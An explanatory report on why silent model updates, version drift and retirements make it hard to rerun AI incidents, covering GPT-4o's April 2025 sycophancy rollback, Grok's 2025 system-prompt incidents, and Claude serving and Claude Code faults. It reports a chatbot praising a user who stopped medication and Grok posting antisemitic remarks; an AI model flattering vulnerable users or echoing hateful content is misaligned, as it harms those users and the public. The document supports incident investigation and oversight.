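# Silent model updates and version drift as obstacles to rerunning deployed AI incidents

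## What it takes to rerun an AI incident

In late April 2025, a user reportedly told ChatGPT that they had stopped taking their medication and were hearing radio signals through the walls. According to Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief*, ChatGPT replied, "I'm proud of you for speaking your truth so clearly and powerfully." An investigator would want to know whether ChatGPT would still have encouraged the user if they had not mentioned the radio signals.

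The direct way to find out is to rerun the conversation twice, once as it stood and once without that one line, and see whether the behaviour depends on the line. This counterfactual rerun requires the system that gave the original reply. ChatGPT is a hosted system, meaning that its model runs on the servers of its provider, OpenAI, and everyone else reaches it through an app or a programming interface (API). Providers often change such systems. OpenAI had released an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, on 25 April and began withdrawing it three days later, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). A Verge editor who entered the same text got a more measured answer, if a copy of the Verge's report on techyes is accurate. We can conclude very little from that answer, because the editor may have reached a different version or had different memories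 stored in the account, or the model may have generated a different reply by chance.

*Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) uses the term single-incident causal analysis for working out what happened in one event and why, and describes incident analysis in AI safety as nascent. Aviation and medicine have analyzed incidents for much longer, and Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025) borrow from both fields in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*. They ask that every incident report name the exact model and system version and include runtime details such as random seeds, because a reconstruction may need the same version in the same runtime environment.

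### How a hosted model produces an answer

The core of a chatbot is a large file of numbers called weights. Given some text, a computer uses the weights to calculate a probability for every possible next token (a word or part of a word), picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process. The developer sets the weights by training, first on a huge body of text and then in a shorter stage called post-training, which uses human ratings and worked examples to move the model toward the tone and refusals the developer wants. Because post-training changes the same file, a chatbot can keep its name and general knowledge but respond differently to a distressed user.

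The model's input includes a system prompt as well as what the user typed. Scaffolding, the software around the model, puts this prompt before the user's text. It contains standing instructions from the provider or from a firm that builds its own product on the API. Outsiders sometimes obtain a copy. Fortune (2025) reported that a user called Pliny had posted two GPT-4o system prompts, one from before the rollback and one from after. A reader of such a post cannot confirm that the text is complete or that it was in force for a particular conversation.

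The scaffolding may also add material from retrieval (a search over documents or the web) and from memory (what the product has stored about this user from earlier sessions). Both change even when the model stays the same. An agent, meaning a system that acts as well as talks, also has tools such as a browser or a payment service. Their output depends on the state of the outside world at that moment, including details like the contents of a shopping cart.

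Safety classifiers are separate models or filters that screen the user's message, the reply or both. The same model can be deployed with different classifiers. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) points out that one underlying GPT-5 model behaves differently on Microsoft's Azure service than on OpenAI's own API, because Azure applies a content filter by default that the API lacks. Some checks also run while the model is working. For GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, OpenAI's *Changelog* describes monitoring of agent work that can stop a conversation for review. This could end a rerun of a harmful incident before it reaches the behaviour in question.

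Many products offer several models and use a router to choose among them, sending hard questions to a slow model and easy ones to a cheap model. After the launch of GPT-5, Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* welcomed OpenAI's idea of showing users which model was handling their query. That would help, but a family name such as "GPT-5" covers many versions. In Abraham and Bucknall's sample, seven providers ran both a chatbot and an API, and none of them disclosed which dated version the chatbot was using.

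A rerun also needs the original sampling settings. The best known is temperature, which controls how often the system picks a token other than the most likely one. API callers have long been able to set it, but GPT-6 Astra accepts no custom temperature and returns no log probabilities (the logarithms of the probabilities it gives to possible next tokens). Finally, the serving hardware and software can affect the output. Computers round as they add, so the order of additions slightly changes the result, and that order can depend on how many other users' requests the server is processing in the same batch. In *Causal Agent Replay*, Shah (2026) gives this as a reason hosted models vary from run to run even at temperature zero. Hosts may also quantize a model, storing its weights at lower numerical precision to save memory. Together AI publishes the precision at which it serves OpenAI's open-weight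 model gpt-oss-120b, but Groq, which serves the same weights, does not.

All of these layers together, as they stood at one moment, make up the system state.

| Layer | Who controls it | What an outsider can see |
|---|---|---|
| Weights and post-training | Model developer | A general description in published documentation; the weights themselves only if the developer releases them |
| System prompt | Provider in its own app, deploying firm on the API | Occasionally a published or leaked copy |
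| Safety classifiers | Provider or hosting service | A refusal or a halted conversation |
| Retrieval and memory | Whoever runs the product; users can often edit their own memories | Sources and memories that the app displays, seldom the exact text inserted |
| Tools | Deploying firm and outside services | Tool calls, where the product shows them |
| Routing | Provider | At most a model name |
| Sampling settings | API caller where the provider allows it, otherwise the provider | The caller's own settings; nothing in a chat app |
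| Serving hardware and software | Provider or hosting service | Almost nothing |

Outside the largest providers, no single party holds everything needed to rerun an incident. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (Dehghantanha and Homayoun, 2026) describes an imagined case in which a financial firm's assistant, built on another company's model, starts steering clients toward a fraudulent product. The firm has the prompts, the retrieval store and the tool logs. The model's provider has the weights and the fine-tuning data. A regulator starts with some reported outputs and a version label, and later learns that the provider has already updated the model. The paper notes that, in general, investigators can recover the evidence that disappears first, such as the full text assembled for the model, only if somebody was already logging it, while the developer holds the evidence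 that lasts.

### Versions, names and changes

A *snapshot* is a version of a model that is meant never to change. Its name usually contains a date, as in `gpt-5-2025-08-07`, or a hash, which is a short code computed from the contents of the model's files. A snapshot fixes the model but leaves most of the other rows in the table unspecified.

An *alias* is a stable name that the provider can point to different snapshots over time. For example, OpenAI's `chat-latest` points to whatever model ChatGPT is using, and it was repointed in June, August and October 2026. A developer who logged only `chat-latest` in July did not record which snapshot they were using. The terminology is not standard, and OpenAI's changelog calls `chat-latest` a snapshot.

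A *silent update* is a change that affects behaviour and that nobody has publicly tied to a named version and date. Abraham and Bucknall, who use the term in this sense, stress that the weights need not change, so an unannounced change to a classifier or a routing rule counts. In May 2025, a modified system prompt led xAI's chatbot Grok to bring up an alleged "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations. xAI explained the change after users had seen its effects.

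*Version drift* is a change over time in the measured behaviour of a system that users call by the same name. On 25 September 2026 OpenAI fixed a fault in how GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna encoded images, kept both names, and advised customers with image inputs to rerun their evaluations. Anyone who had tested the models on images before that date should now expect different scores. Because OpenAI announced the change, this was drift without a silent update. Silent updates also happen without measured drift, when an undisclosed change leaves the scores on a particular test the same.

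A *rollback* replaces a deployed version with an earlier one, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o. It does not necessarily restore the earlier system state, because other layers may have changed since. VentureBeat (2025) quotes an OpenAI model designer who wrote on 28 April that the company had released a first fix the night before and that the system message used at launch had had unintended effects. The name "GPT-4o" in ChatGPT therefore probably covered at least three system states between 25 and 28 April.

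*Retirement* is the date after which a provider no longer serves a model on a given service. Anthropic retired Claude 3 Haiku from its own API on 20 April 2026, but Amazon's Bedrock service listed it until 10 September, 143 days longer. Providers use different terms for retirement. OpenAI's *Deprecations* uses "shut down" for the end of access and "deprecation" for the process of retiring a model, which begins with the announcement. OpenAI set the shutdown of `gpt-5-2025-08-07` for 11 December 2026.

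### The quantity an investigator wants

Let $s$ be the system state and $x$ the original situation, which includes the conversation and anything else that reached the system from outside. Let $x'$ be $x$ with one detail changed. If the detail to be changed is in the system prompt or a stored memory, that prompt or memory moves from $s$ to $x$ and everything else stays where it is.

The same input does not always bring the same output, so a single run says little. The *incident rate*, written $p_s(x)$, is the share of repeated runs of situation $x$ on system state $s$ in which the behaviour appears. With $s_0$ for the state that was running at the time of the incident, the investigator wants the effect

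$$p_{s_0}(x) - p_{s_0}(x').$$

In a hypothetical case, if the chatbot praises the user in 60 of 100 runs of the original message and in 15 of 100 runs without the line about radio signals, the estimated effect is 0.45, and the line mattered a good deal. If it praises the user in 60 runs either way, the estimate is zero and the cause is something else. Shah's method for agents makes the same comparison. It changes one step of a run, lets the agent continue many times, and compares how often the run ends badly.

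Both terms have to come from $s_0$. Suppose the provider has moved on to a state $s_1$, and the investigator compares the original behaviour with an altered run on the new system. What that comparison measures is

$$p_{s_0}(x) - p_{s_1}(x') = \big[p_{s_0}(x) - p_{s_0}(x')\big] + \big[p_{s_0}(x') - p_{s_1}(x')\big].$$

The first bracket is the effect of altering the message. The second is the difference between the two versions on the altered message, which nobody can measure and subtract without $s_0$. Running both messages on $s_1$ avoids mixing the two, but it gives the effect for $s_1$, which was not in use when the harm occurred.

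### Record, replay and counterfactual

"Reconstructing" an incident can mean reading the record, replaying the run, or finding out what would have happened if something had been different.

Reading the record means establishing what the user typed, what the system returned and which tools ran. A complete transcript is enough for this, even after the model is no longer available, if it includes the system prompt and the retrieved text as well as the visible chat. Ku and Siddiqui (2026), in *Verification-Time Dependency on a Disappearing Evaluator*, point out that a durable record outlives the hosted model that produced it, but cannot show how that model would have answered a different question.

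Replaying means getting the same run to happen again, step for step. This is hard even with every file in hand. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, tried it in a simulated environment whose tools failed at random, with a fixed script in place of a language model. They saved the environment at 24 points partway through a run, restored each save into five copies started from the same random seed, and let them continue. The five copies always matched one another, but they differed from the original run at 9 of the 24 points when tools failed 5% of the time, and at 20 of 24 when tools failed 20% of the time. The saves had left out the run's position in its sequence of random numbers. Once the researchers stored that too, every copy matched the original run. They would have missed the problem if they had compared the copies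 only with each other or checked only the final score, which never differed.

Shah adapts an easier kind of replay for agents from software debugging. Every output of the model is recorded and fed back in, so that the surrounding code runs just as it did before. This works without the model, but it stops being useful once anyone changes a detail, because the recorded outputs were responses to the old input and something has to produce new ones.

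Rerunning an incident requires $s_0$. The transcript alone can't show which part of a message caused the reply. Suppose one chatbot praises anybody who reports having stopped their medication, and another does so only if the message also mentions radio signals. The message from April 2025 contains both details, so both chatbots produce the same transcript. The effect of the radio line is zero for the first chatbot and one for the second, but rereading the transcript can't show which chatbot produced it. Pakhomov and Nijkamp argue more generally that a judge who labels the cause of a failure from a finished transcript cannot distinguish a cause from something that merely accompanied it. On Who&When, a benchmark Shah cites, the best language-model judges identified the step responsible for an agent's failure about 14% of the time.

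Any account a model gives of its reasons in a transcript is a poor substitute for a rerun. Ezell and colleagues want investigators to have these reasoning traces because they can expose a false assumption or a stated plan, but they caution that the traces do not always reflect the reasoning behind the output. In data that Ku and Siddiqui reanalysed, two Llama models each decided the same 50 cases three times at temperature zero. In 38 of the 100 pairings of model and case, the decision stayed the same in all three runs while the text of the stated reason changed. This evidence is limited because the wording can change without changing the meaning, but a justification that varies while the decision stays the same is poor evidence of what the decision depended on.

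The counterfactual task is in one respect less demanding than exact replay. Because the effect is a difference between two rates, the restored system has to produce the behaviour as often as the original did, but it need not repeat the original run token for token. Pakhomov and Nijkamp ask investigators to show by measurement that the two systems' rates match.

A reviewer who has completely lost access to $s_0$ has two ways to learn how it would have responded to the altered situation $x'$. The first is to infer the response from the transcript, which Pakhomov and Nijkamp would accept if the method had proved accurate on cases where researchers actually intervened. The second is to consult saved outputs from running $x'$ on the old system while it was still available, which helps only with questions somebody thought to ask in time. If neither option is available, Ku and Siddiqui advise the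 reviewer to state that the evidence is unavailable and not to substitute another model without saying so.

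## How GPT-4o, Grok and Claude changed around known failures

The flattering version of GPT-4o was fully deployed in ChatGPT for about three days before OpenAI began withdrawing it. Those days were the best chance to rerun the conversation about the medication and the radio signals, but OpenAI changed the system prompt during that time.

### GPT-4o in the last week of April 2025

According to the full account OpenAI published on 2 May 2025, the company rolled out the update on 24 and 25 April. It monitored early usage and user feedback over the next two days, and by 27 April it had decided that the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the quickest fix available, and on 28 April it began a full rollback to the previous version. The rollback took about 24 hours because OpenAI wanted to keep the service stable. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive,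 announced on 29 April that the rollback was complete for free accounts and that paying users would follow later that day, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone* (2025).

Some people used the new model before 24 April because OpenAI A/B tested it on a small number of users before launch, as it does with other candidate models. A strange reply from earlier in April could therefore have come from the new version, and only OpenAI's records would show which accounts had it.

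| Period (2025) | Model behind the name "GPT-4o" in ChatGPT | System prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Shortly before 24 April | Previous version; new version for users in the A/B test | Not officially published |
| 24 to 25 April | Previous or new version, depending on the account | Launch prompt for the new version |
| 25 April to late on 27 April | New version | Launch prompt |
| Late on 27 April to 28 April | New version | Patched prompt |
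| 28 to 29 April | New or previous version, with free accounts switched first | Patched prompt, at least for the new version |
| From 29 April | Previous version | Unknown; OpenAI changed it on 12 May |

The last row is uncertain because OpenAI did not explain what happened to Sunday's patch after it restored the old model. Willison (2025), a software developer who blogs about language models, interpreted the patch as a temporary fix. If he was right, OpenAI made another, unannounced prompt change around 29 April. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, the company edited GPT-4o's system instructions again on 12 May to make sure it called the image generation tool, so the restored system stayed the same for two weeks at most.

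OpenAI never published the wording of the patch either. Willison thought it had removed an instruction to "try to match the user's vibe", but he acknowledged that OpenAI had not confirmed this. OpenAI claimed only that the patch mitigated much of the harm, and it gave no figures. Mikhail Parakhin, a former Microsoft executive quoted by The Decoder, doubted that prompting could do much, since a model trained to flatter has that tendency in its weights. Sending the same messages to the new model under both prompts and comparing the incident rates would have settled this. On the night of 27 April, only OpenAI had everything it needed for that comparison.

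In its note of 25 April, OpenAI wrote that the update changed when GPT-4o saved memories. A user who chatted over that weekend may therefore have memories that the previous version would not have saved. OpenAI did not mention deleting any. If memories saved under the withdrawn version stayed in the account, the restored model was using them, and a test on that account after 29 April would not have matched the system from before the update.

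### Whether anyone could call the April version through the API

On 27 March 2025 OpenAI announced an earlier GPT-4o update and made it available to developers as the newest snapshot of `chatgpt-4o-latest`, which Willison identified at the time as an alias. The note of 25 April doesn't mention the API. The Decoder wrote on 26 April that the alias still pointed to the most recent ChatGPT model, which would include the new version, but it did not describe a test. Developers could probably call the flattering model for a few days, though OpenAI's published notes do not confirm this. A developer who saved outputs from the alias that weekend may have samples of the new model running without ChatGPT's system prompt or memory.

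In March OpenAI had also promised to bring the improvements to a dated model within weeks. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026), a study of the users who campaigned to keep GPT-4o, found that OpenAI had not done so. The newest fixed snapshot of GPT-4o is still `gpt-4o-2024-11-20`, and OpenAI removed the alias on 17 February 2026. No outsider can now call the version OpenAI withdrew in April 2025 or the one it put back.

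When OpenAI withdrew the April 2025 update to GPT-4o, it probably restored the version from March. *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, an article on a DeepLearning.AI site, names the withdrawn version as `gpt-4o-2025-04-25` and the restored one as `gpt-4o-2024-11-20`. OpenAI's own accounts of the rollback use neither name, and its release notes list further GPT-4o updates on 29 January and 27 March 2025. An investigator who relied on the article would compare the April replies with the November snapshot, which is probably two updates older than the model that preceded them.

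Later accounts can also be imprecise about dates. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026), an audit of chatbot interfaces, reports that OpenAI rolled back the change "after a week", but by OpenAI's dates, the rollback ended four or five days after the rollout. The difference hardly matters to most readers, but an investigator relying on the paper to match a transcript from 30 April to a version would choose the wrong one.

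### What OpenAI gave as the cause

In its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI described the withdrawn update as overly flattering and promised to give more weight to long-term user satisfaction. On 2 May, it explained how the update had been trained. The update combined several changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data, and each had looked beneficial when OpenAI assessed it individually. One was a new reward signal, a score that training pushes the model to increase, based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of replies. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. It thinks the ratings probably made the problem worse because users sometimes prefer an agreeable answer.

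OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and wrote that the changes "may have played a part". It had seen stored memories worsen the flattery in some cases but had no evidence that they did so broadly.

Rerunning conversations could not confirm OpenAI's claim about the reward signal, even with access to the April model, because a rerun changes a detail of the situation but not the weights. To find out whether the thumbs ratings caused the flattery, OpenAI would have to train a second model without them and compare the two, and its account doesn't report doing this. An investigator with the April version could test the claim about memory by running the same message with and without the user's memories, as long as somebody had saved the memories as well as the chat.

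OpenAI also had no baseline for sycophancy, since none of its pre-deployment checks tested for it. Its other tests looked good, users in the A/B test seemed to like the model, and OpenAI launched it although some expert testers thought it felt "slightly off". The account gives no figure for how often the April version or the one before it flattered people.

Most of the public evidence from outsiders is screenshots. Live Science's *'Annoying' version of ChatGPT pulled after chatbot wouldn't stop flattering users* describes one in which ChatGPT reassured a user who claimed to have saved a toaster at the cost of three cows and two cats. Another user presented a joke business plan to sell excrement on a stick, and ChatGPT called it genius. Willison links to the prompt behind that reply, so it is one of the few cases that someone else could have rerun that weekend. Screenshots like these show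 that the system could produce such replies, but they can't be used to estimate an incident rate, because people post the most striking replies and discard the dull ones.

Soon after the rollback, Adler asked in *Is ChatGPT actually fixed now?* whether the problem had gone away and what a sycophancy test would have found if OpenAI had run one. By then, researchers could test only the restored version. A new test could measure how sycophantic ChatGPT still was, but not how much the rollback had improved it, unless someone had already asked the April version the same questions.

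### What OpenAI disclosed, then and later

OpenAI admitted that it had not proactively announced the update, because it expected the change to be subtle, and that its release notes had not contained enough information. A release note dated 25 April did describe the model as "more proactive" and better at guiding conversations, but it gave no version name, and readers could not have predicted from it that ChatGPT would congratulate people on giving up their medication.

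Some of that vagueness arises because developers don't fully know how an update changes a model. When OpenAI updated GPT-4o in August 2024, it wrote that it would like to explain exactly how the replies differed, but that how to measure and communicate such changes was still a research problem. With better release notes, an investigator could learn when a system changed, but probably not how it would have handled a particular message.

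After the rollback, OpenAI promised to announce even subtle updates and to list their known limitations. It has kept the first promise at least in part. In January 2026, for example, it announced a change to GPT-5.2's system prompt, although the note describes only the intended effect and omits the text. OpenAI has been less consistent about listing limitations. It listed them for a voice update in June 2025, but its notes on GPT-5.2 Instant of 10 February 2026 and GPT-5.3 Instant of 16 March mention only improvements. OpenAI also withdrew a snapshot of o4-mini, a smaller model, in June 2025, less than a week after deploying it, because automated monitoring had picked up more content flags. The one-sentence note doesn't identify the snapshot or describe what users had been asking.

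### GPT-4o after the rollback

For most of a year, people could still select an option called GPT-4o in ChatGPT. OpenAI removed it when GPT-5 launched in August 2025, then restored it after users protested. In September, Wu recounts, the head of ChatGPT confirmed that the system might switch models mid-chat when the conversation turned to sensitive or emotional topics, regardless of the user's selection. On 3 October, OpenAI changed this routing and began sending conversations with signs of acute distress to GPT-5 Instant if the user had chosen an older kind of model that answers without a reasoning stage.

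GPT-4o is one such model. Someone who selected it that autumn and typed in the message about medication and radio signals might well have received a reply from GPT-5. OpenAI wrote that ChatGPT would identify the active model when asked, but a tester who didn't ask could have mistaken GPT-5's reply for an improvement in GPT-4o.

OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, after about two weeks' notice. Users cannot reach a retired model by reopening an old conversation. When OpenAI retired GPT-5.1 the following month, it moved existing chats to the corresponding current models, so anyone who continued an old chat would get answers from a different model in the same transcript.

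### Grok's instructions

Grok answers questions that people post publicly on the social network X. If xAI's explanations are right, Grok failed three times in 2025 because of the instructions in its system prompt. A system prompt is ordinary text, so in principle it is the easiest part of a system's state to save.

In February 2025, X users discovered that an update to Grok's prompt had briefly stopped it from naming Elon Musk, who owns xAI, or Donald Trump as prominent spreaders of misinformation. xAI blamed a former OpenAI employee who it said had not absorbed xAI's culture, according to Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI*.

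The "white genocide" incident of 14 May was harder to miss. For a few hours, Grok raised the subject even when somebody asked about a baseball player's statistics. 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About 'White Genocide'?* (2025) quotes xAI's explanation that an unauthorized change was made to the prompt at about 3:15 that morning, Pacific time. The change directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic, but the quoted statement does not include the wording. Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* reported that the edit had bypassed xAI's review process, and that the company promised extra checks, a team to monitor Grok around the clock and publication of its system prompts on GitHub. Grok also questioned the death toll of the Holocaust at around this time, and The Decoder (2025) noted that xAI had not clarified whether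 the same edit was responsible. Someone with the model and the prompts from before and after the edit could have answered that question in an afternoon.

Grok's prompts were public by July, so the third incident is a fair test of what publishing them achieves. PBS reported that xAI added a line over the weekend of 4 July telling Grok not to shy away from politically incorrect claims. On 8 July, Grok posted antisemitic remarks and praised Hitler. Reporters found the new line in the public prompt and saw xAI remove it that night.

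A few days later xAI gave a different explanation. According to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*, an update at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July caused upstream code to add deprecated instructions to Grok's input. The update was live for 16 hours. xAI then ran what it called ablations, removing pieces of the instructions to see which ones mattered, and blamed three lines that Willison reproduces. One told Grok that it was not afraid to offend politically correct people, another told it to reflect the tone and context of the post it was answering, and a third told it to reply like a human and keep things engaging. The line reporters had found on GitHub resembled the first of these but was worded differently. An outsider who copied the public prompt on 8 July and ran it would have been testing different instructions from the ones in use.

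xAI's ablations are counterfactual reruns, carried out by the one party that had the original system. The published result is thin. The statement has no incident rates, names no model version and doesn't say how many posts xAI tried. xAI put the blame on the prompt and not on the underlying model, as The Decoder reported, but Musk wrote on 12 July that he had spent hours trying to fix the problem through the system prompt and that too much "garbage" was coming from the foundation model. Maginative reproduces the post. Both accounts could be partly right. A line about matching the tone of a thread might be harmless with one model and disastrous with another, and testing the three lines on two different models would show whether that was so.

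No outsider appears to have published a reproduction of any of the three incidents from xAI's published prompts. Reproducing the July incident would have been difficult, even though xAI disclosed more of the deprecated instructions than the three lines it blamed. The Decoder reported that these included an instruction not to blindly follow mainstream opinion or the media. But xAI changed other parts of the system within days. It announced unspecified measures to block hate speech before Grok could post, then restructured the code that had let the old instructions in, and then launched Grok 4. A rerun would also need the original thread, because according to xAI, Grok was echoing what users had already written there. The Decoder found that some of the offending posts had been deleted.

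### Claude's serving faults in August and September 2025

Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) attributes the degraded answers from its Claude models in late summer 2025 to infrastructure bugs alone. The model names stayed the same throughout, so pinning a dated snapshot did not protect developers.

The first bug was a routing error. From 5 August, Anthropic's system sent some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers set up for an upcoming version with a much larger context window, the amount of text a model can take in at once. At first this affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests. On 29 August, a routine change in how Anthropic spread requests over its servers caused many more to be misrouted, with a peak of 16% during one hour on 31 August. About 30% of users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had at least one message misrouted during this period. The error rarely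 affected customers who reached Claude through other companies' clouds. The peak was 0.18% on Amazon's Bedrock and below 0.0004% on Google's Vertex AI.

A fault like this makes the incident rate depend on where requests happen to go. If a share $q$ of requests reaches faulty servers, the rate an outsider measures is

$$p = q\,p_{\text{faulty}} + (1-q)\,p_{\text{sound}}.$$

The rate moved at the end of August because $q$ rose from 0.008 to as much as 0.16, while each group of servers behaved as before. When $q$ is small, reruns can easily miss the fault. If an investigator in mid-August had rerun a failed prompt 100 times in fresh conversations, each with an independent 0.8% chance of being misrouted, the chance that every run reached a sound server would have been $0.992^{100}$, or about 45%. At the peak, 20 runs would have missed the fault only about 3% of the time. Anthropic's routing was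 also "sticky", so once a request had gone to the wrong server, the follow-up messages usually went there too. An affected user could have received poor answers all afternoon while a colleague with the same prompt saw nothing wrong.

The second bug began on 25 August, when Anthropic misconfigured its TPU servers, which run on Google's AI chips. The error occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that didn't belong in the reply, so Thai or Chinese characters appeared in some answers to English questions. It affected Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 until 28 August and Sonnet 4 until 2 September.

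The third was the hardest to find. The system ranks candidate tokens by probability before choosing one. On the TPU servers, parts of this calculation ran at different numerical precision and could give different results for the most probable token, so the best token sometimes dropped out. Anthropic patched the symptom in December 2024. In late August 2025 it rewrote the code to fix the cause and removed the patch, which had also been hiding a fault in a shortcut for finding the most probable tokens. The shortcut sometimes returned completely wrong results, but only for certain batch sizes and model configurations.

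According to Anthropic, the third bug appeared or disappeared depending on which operations ran before or after it and whether debugging tools were on. The same prompt could succeed on one request and fail on the next. Anthropic confirmed the bug in Haiku 3.5 and saw user reports consistent with it in Opus 3. It could not reproduce the bug in Sonnet 4, but rolled the change back there as a precaution. This is worrying for anyone planning a rerun, because Anthropic had the weights, the code and the servers and still could not determine whether one of its main models had been affected.

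Anthropic gave other reasons for the slow diagnosis. Its evaluations missed the problem, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. Three bugs with different symptoms on different platforms looked like random variation. Its privacy rules also limit when engineers may read conversations that users have not submitted as feedback. These rules protect users, but they kept engineers from reading the exchanges they needed to reproduce the faults.

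Users began complaining in early August. Anthropic opened an investigation late that month and posted updates on its status page in September. Anthropic's *Model output quality* (2025) records that by 12 September the company had identified the causes and deployed mitigations. The detailed postmortem followed on 17 September, six weeks after the first bug appeared. It is the most informative disclosure of the 2025 cases, with dates, affected models and percentages, but customers can't use it to check whether a particular request went to a faulty server.

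### Two explained changes in 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic each explained a change of this kind in early 2026, and in both cases much of the trouble came from settings around the model.

The OpenAI case concerned thinking time, which is how long a reasoning model works on a question before answering. On 10 January 2026, the company lowered two of the thinking-time settings for GPT-5.2 Thinking in ChatGPT because users seemed to prefer faster replies, and accidentally lowered a third, called Extended. For 25 days, users who chose Extended got less thinking time than before under the same label. OpenAI restored the setting on 4 February and explained the error in its release notes, which contain no separate entry for 10 January.

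The other case is closer to an incident investigation. In March and April 2026 users complained that Claude Code had become worse, and Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traced the complaints to three changes. On 4 March the company lowered the default reasoning effort from high to medium to avoid long waits, then reversed this on 7 April. On 26 March it introduced a feature meant to clear Claude's old reasoning once when a user returned to a session after more than an hour. A bug caused the feature to clear the reasoning again on every later turn, which made Claude forgetful and repetitive. Anthropic fixed the bug on 10 April. On 16 April it added an instruction to the system prompt that limited text between tool calls to 25 words and most final answers to 100, and it removed the instruction on 20 April.

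These periods overlapped. Someone who used Opus 4.6 in Claude Code with the default settings, and often came back to idle sessions, went through five different configurations between 4 March and 20 April:

- medium effort (from 4 March)
- medium effort with the reasoning bug (from 26 March)
- high effort with the bug (from 7 April)
- high effort without it (from 10 April)
- high effort with the length limits (from 16 April)

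The API was unaffected, so a developer who tried to reproduce a bad session by sending the same prompt straight to Opus 4.6 would have found nothing wrong.

Anthropic also had trouble reproducing the faults. An internal experiment with message queues interfered, and an unrelated change to how Claude Code displayed reasoning suppressed the bug in most sessions, even when staff tested the public build. Anthropic took more than a week to confirm the cause. The length limits had passed several weeks of testing, and Anthropic caught their effect only when it removed lines of the system prompt one at a time and ran a broader set of evaluations, one of which showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. Like xAI's ablations, these were counterfactual reruns on a system the company still had, but Anthropic published the size of the effect and the exact wording that caused it.

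Outsiders also had useful evidence because session records survived. InfoQ (2026) describes an independent audit in which Stella Laurenzo analysed 6,852 session files containing 234,760 tool calls. She found that Claude had shifted from researching a problem first toward editing first, and that its reasoning had become shallower. InfoQ notes that the postmortem doesn't verify every claim in the audit, though the symptoms match closely. Logs on this scale can show that something changed, but they are much weaker evidence of the cause, because users bring different tasks from week to week and the three changes overlapped.

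The Claude Code changes are also the easiest to recreate. Users can select medium effort. Anthropic published the API setting that discarded old reasoning, so a developer could apply it on every turn. Anyone can paste the length limits into a system prompt. These steps allow a fair test of each cause for as long as Anthropic serves the models, though they don't restore the whole product as it was in April 2026.

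The table gives the time from each change until the provider altered or removed it. The last column concerns people outside the provider.

| Case | Layer changed | Time until changed again | What the provider disclosed | What outsiders could still rerun |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, April 2025 | Weights, then system prompt | 2 to 3 days to the prompt patch; 4 to 5 days to the end of the rollback | Dates and tentative causes; no version name or prompt text | Only an older GPT-4o snapshot |
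| o4-mini, June 2025 | Model snapshot | Less than a week | One sentence on content flags | Nothing identifiable |
| Grok, February 2025 | System prompt | Brief; exact time not given | Blame on one employee | A guess at the instruction, on another version |
| Grok, May 2025 | System prompt | A few hours | Time and general nature of the edit | A guess at the instruction, on another version |
| Grok, July 2025 | Deprecated instructions added by upstream code | 16 hours | Timing, the added instructions and the three lines blamed | The added instructions, on another version |
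| Claude routing, August 2025 | Routing | 30 days to the first fix; up to 44 days on Bedrock | Dates, affected model and shares of requests | The prompts, on repaired servers |
| Claude stray characters, August 2025 | Serving configuration | 8 days | Dates and affected models | The prompts, on repaired servers |
| Claude token selection, August 2025 | Serving software | About 10 days for Haiku 3.5; 18 for Opus 3 | Detailed cause; effect on Sonnet 4 unresolved | The prompts, on repaired servers |
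| GPT-5.2 Extended thinking, January 2026 | Thinking-time setting | 25 days | Dates and admission of error | Not the lowered setting, whose value is unpublished |
| Claude Code effort, March 2026 | Default setting | 34 days | Notice in the product at the time; later postmortem | Medium effort, while the models are served |
| Claude Code reasoning bug, March 2026 | Scaffolding | 15 days | Cause, dates and API setting | An imitation through the API |
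| Claude Code length limits, April 2026 | System prompt | 4 days | Exact wording and one measured effect | The instruction, while the models are served |

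## How much behaviour differs from one version to the next

After the GPT-4o and Grok incidents of 2025, outsiders could rerun the prompts only on a different version of the system. How much they could learn from those reruns depends on how similarly two versions respond to the same input. Researchers have been measuring this similarity since 2023.

### GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in March and June 2023

Chen, Zaharia and Zou compared the March and June 2023 versions of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (2023). They sent each version the same prompts through the API, left the system prompt at its default and set the temperature to 0.1 to limit random variation. The eight tasks were two kinds of maths problem, sensitive questions, an opinion survey, questions that require several facts, programming, a US medical licensing exam and visual puzzles.

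GPT-4's accuracy at telling prime numbers from composite ones, the result that drew most attention, fell from 84.0% to 51.1%, close to chance, while GPT-3.5's rose from 49.6% to 76.2%. The March version of GPT-4 followed the prompt's instruction to think step by step before answering yes or no, and its replies averaged 638 characters. The June version generally skipped the steps and gave only the answer, averaging about four characters.

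Chen and colleagues also asked the questions without the step-by-step instruction.

| Version | Accuracy without the instruction | Accuracy with it | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March | 59.6% | 84.0% | +24.4 |
| GPT-4, June | 51.0% | 51.1% | +0.1 |
| GPT-3.5, March | 50.5% | 49.6% | −0.9 |
| GPT-3.5, June | 60.4% | 76.2% | +15.8 |

This is in effect a counterfactual rerun that changes one phrase. The phrase had a large effect on GPT-4's behaviour in March and none in June. Someone who could test the phrase only on the June version would have wrongly concluded that it had never had an effect.

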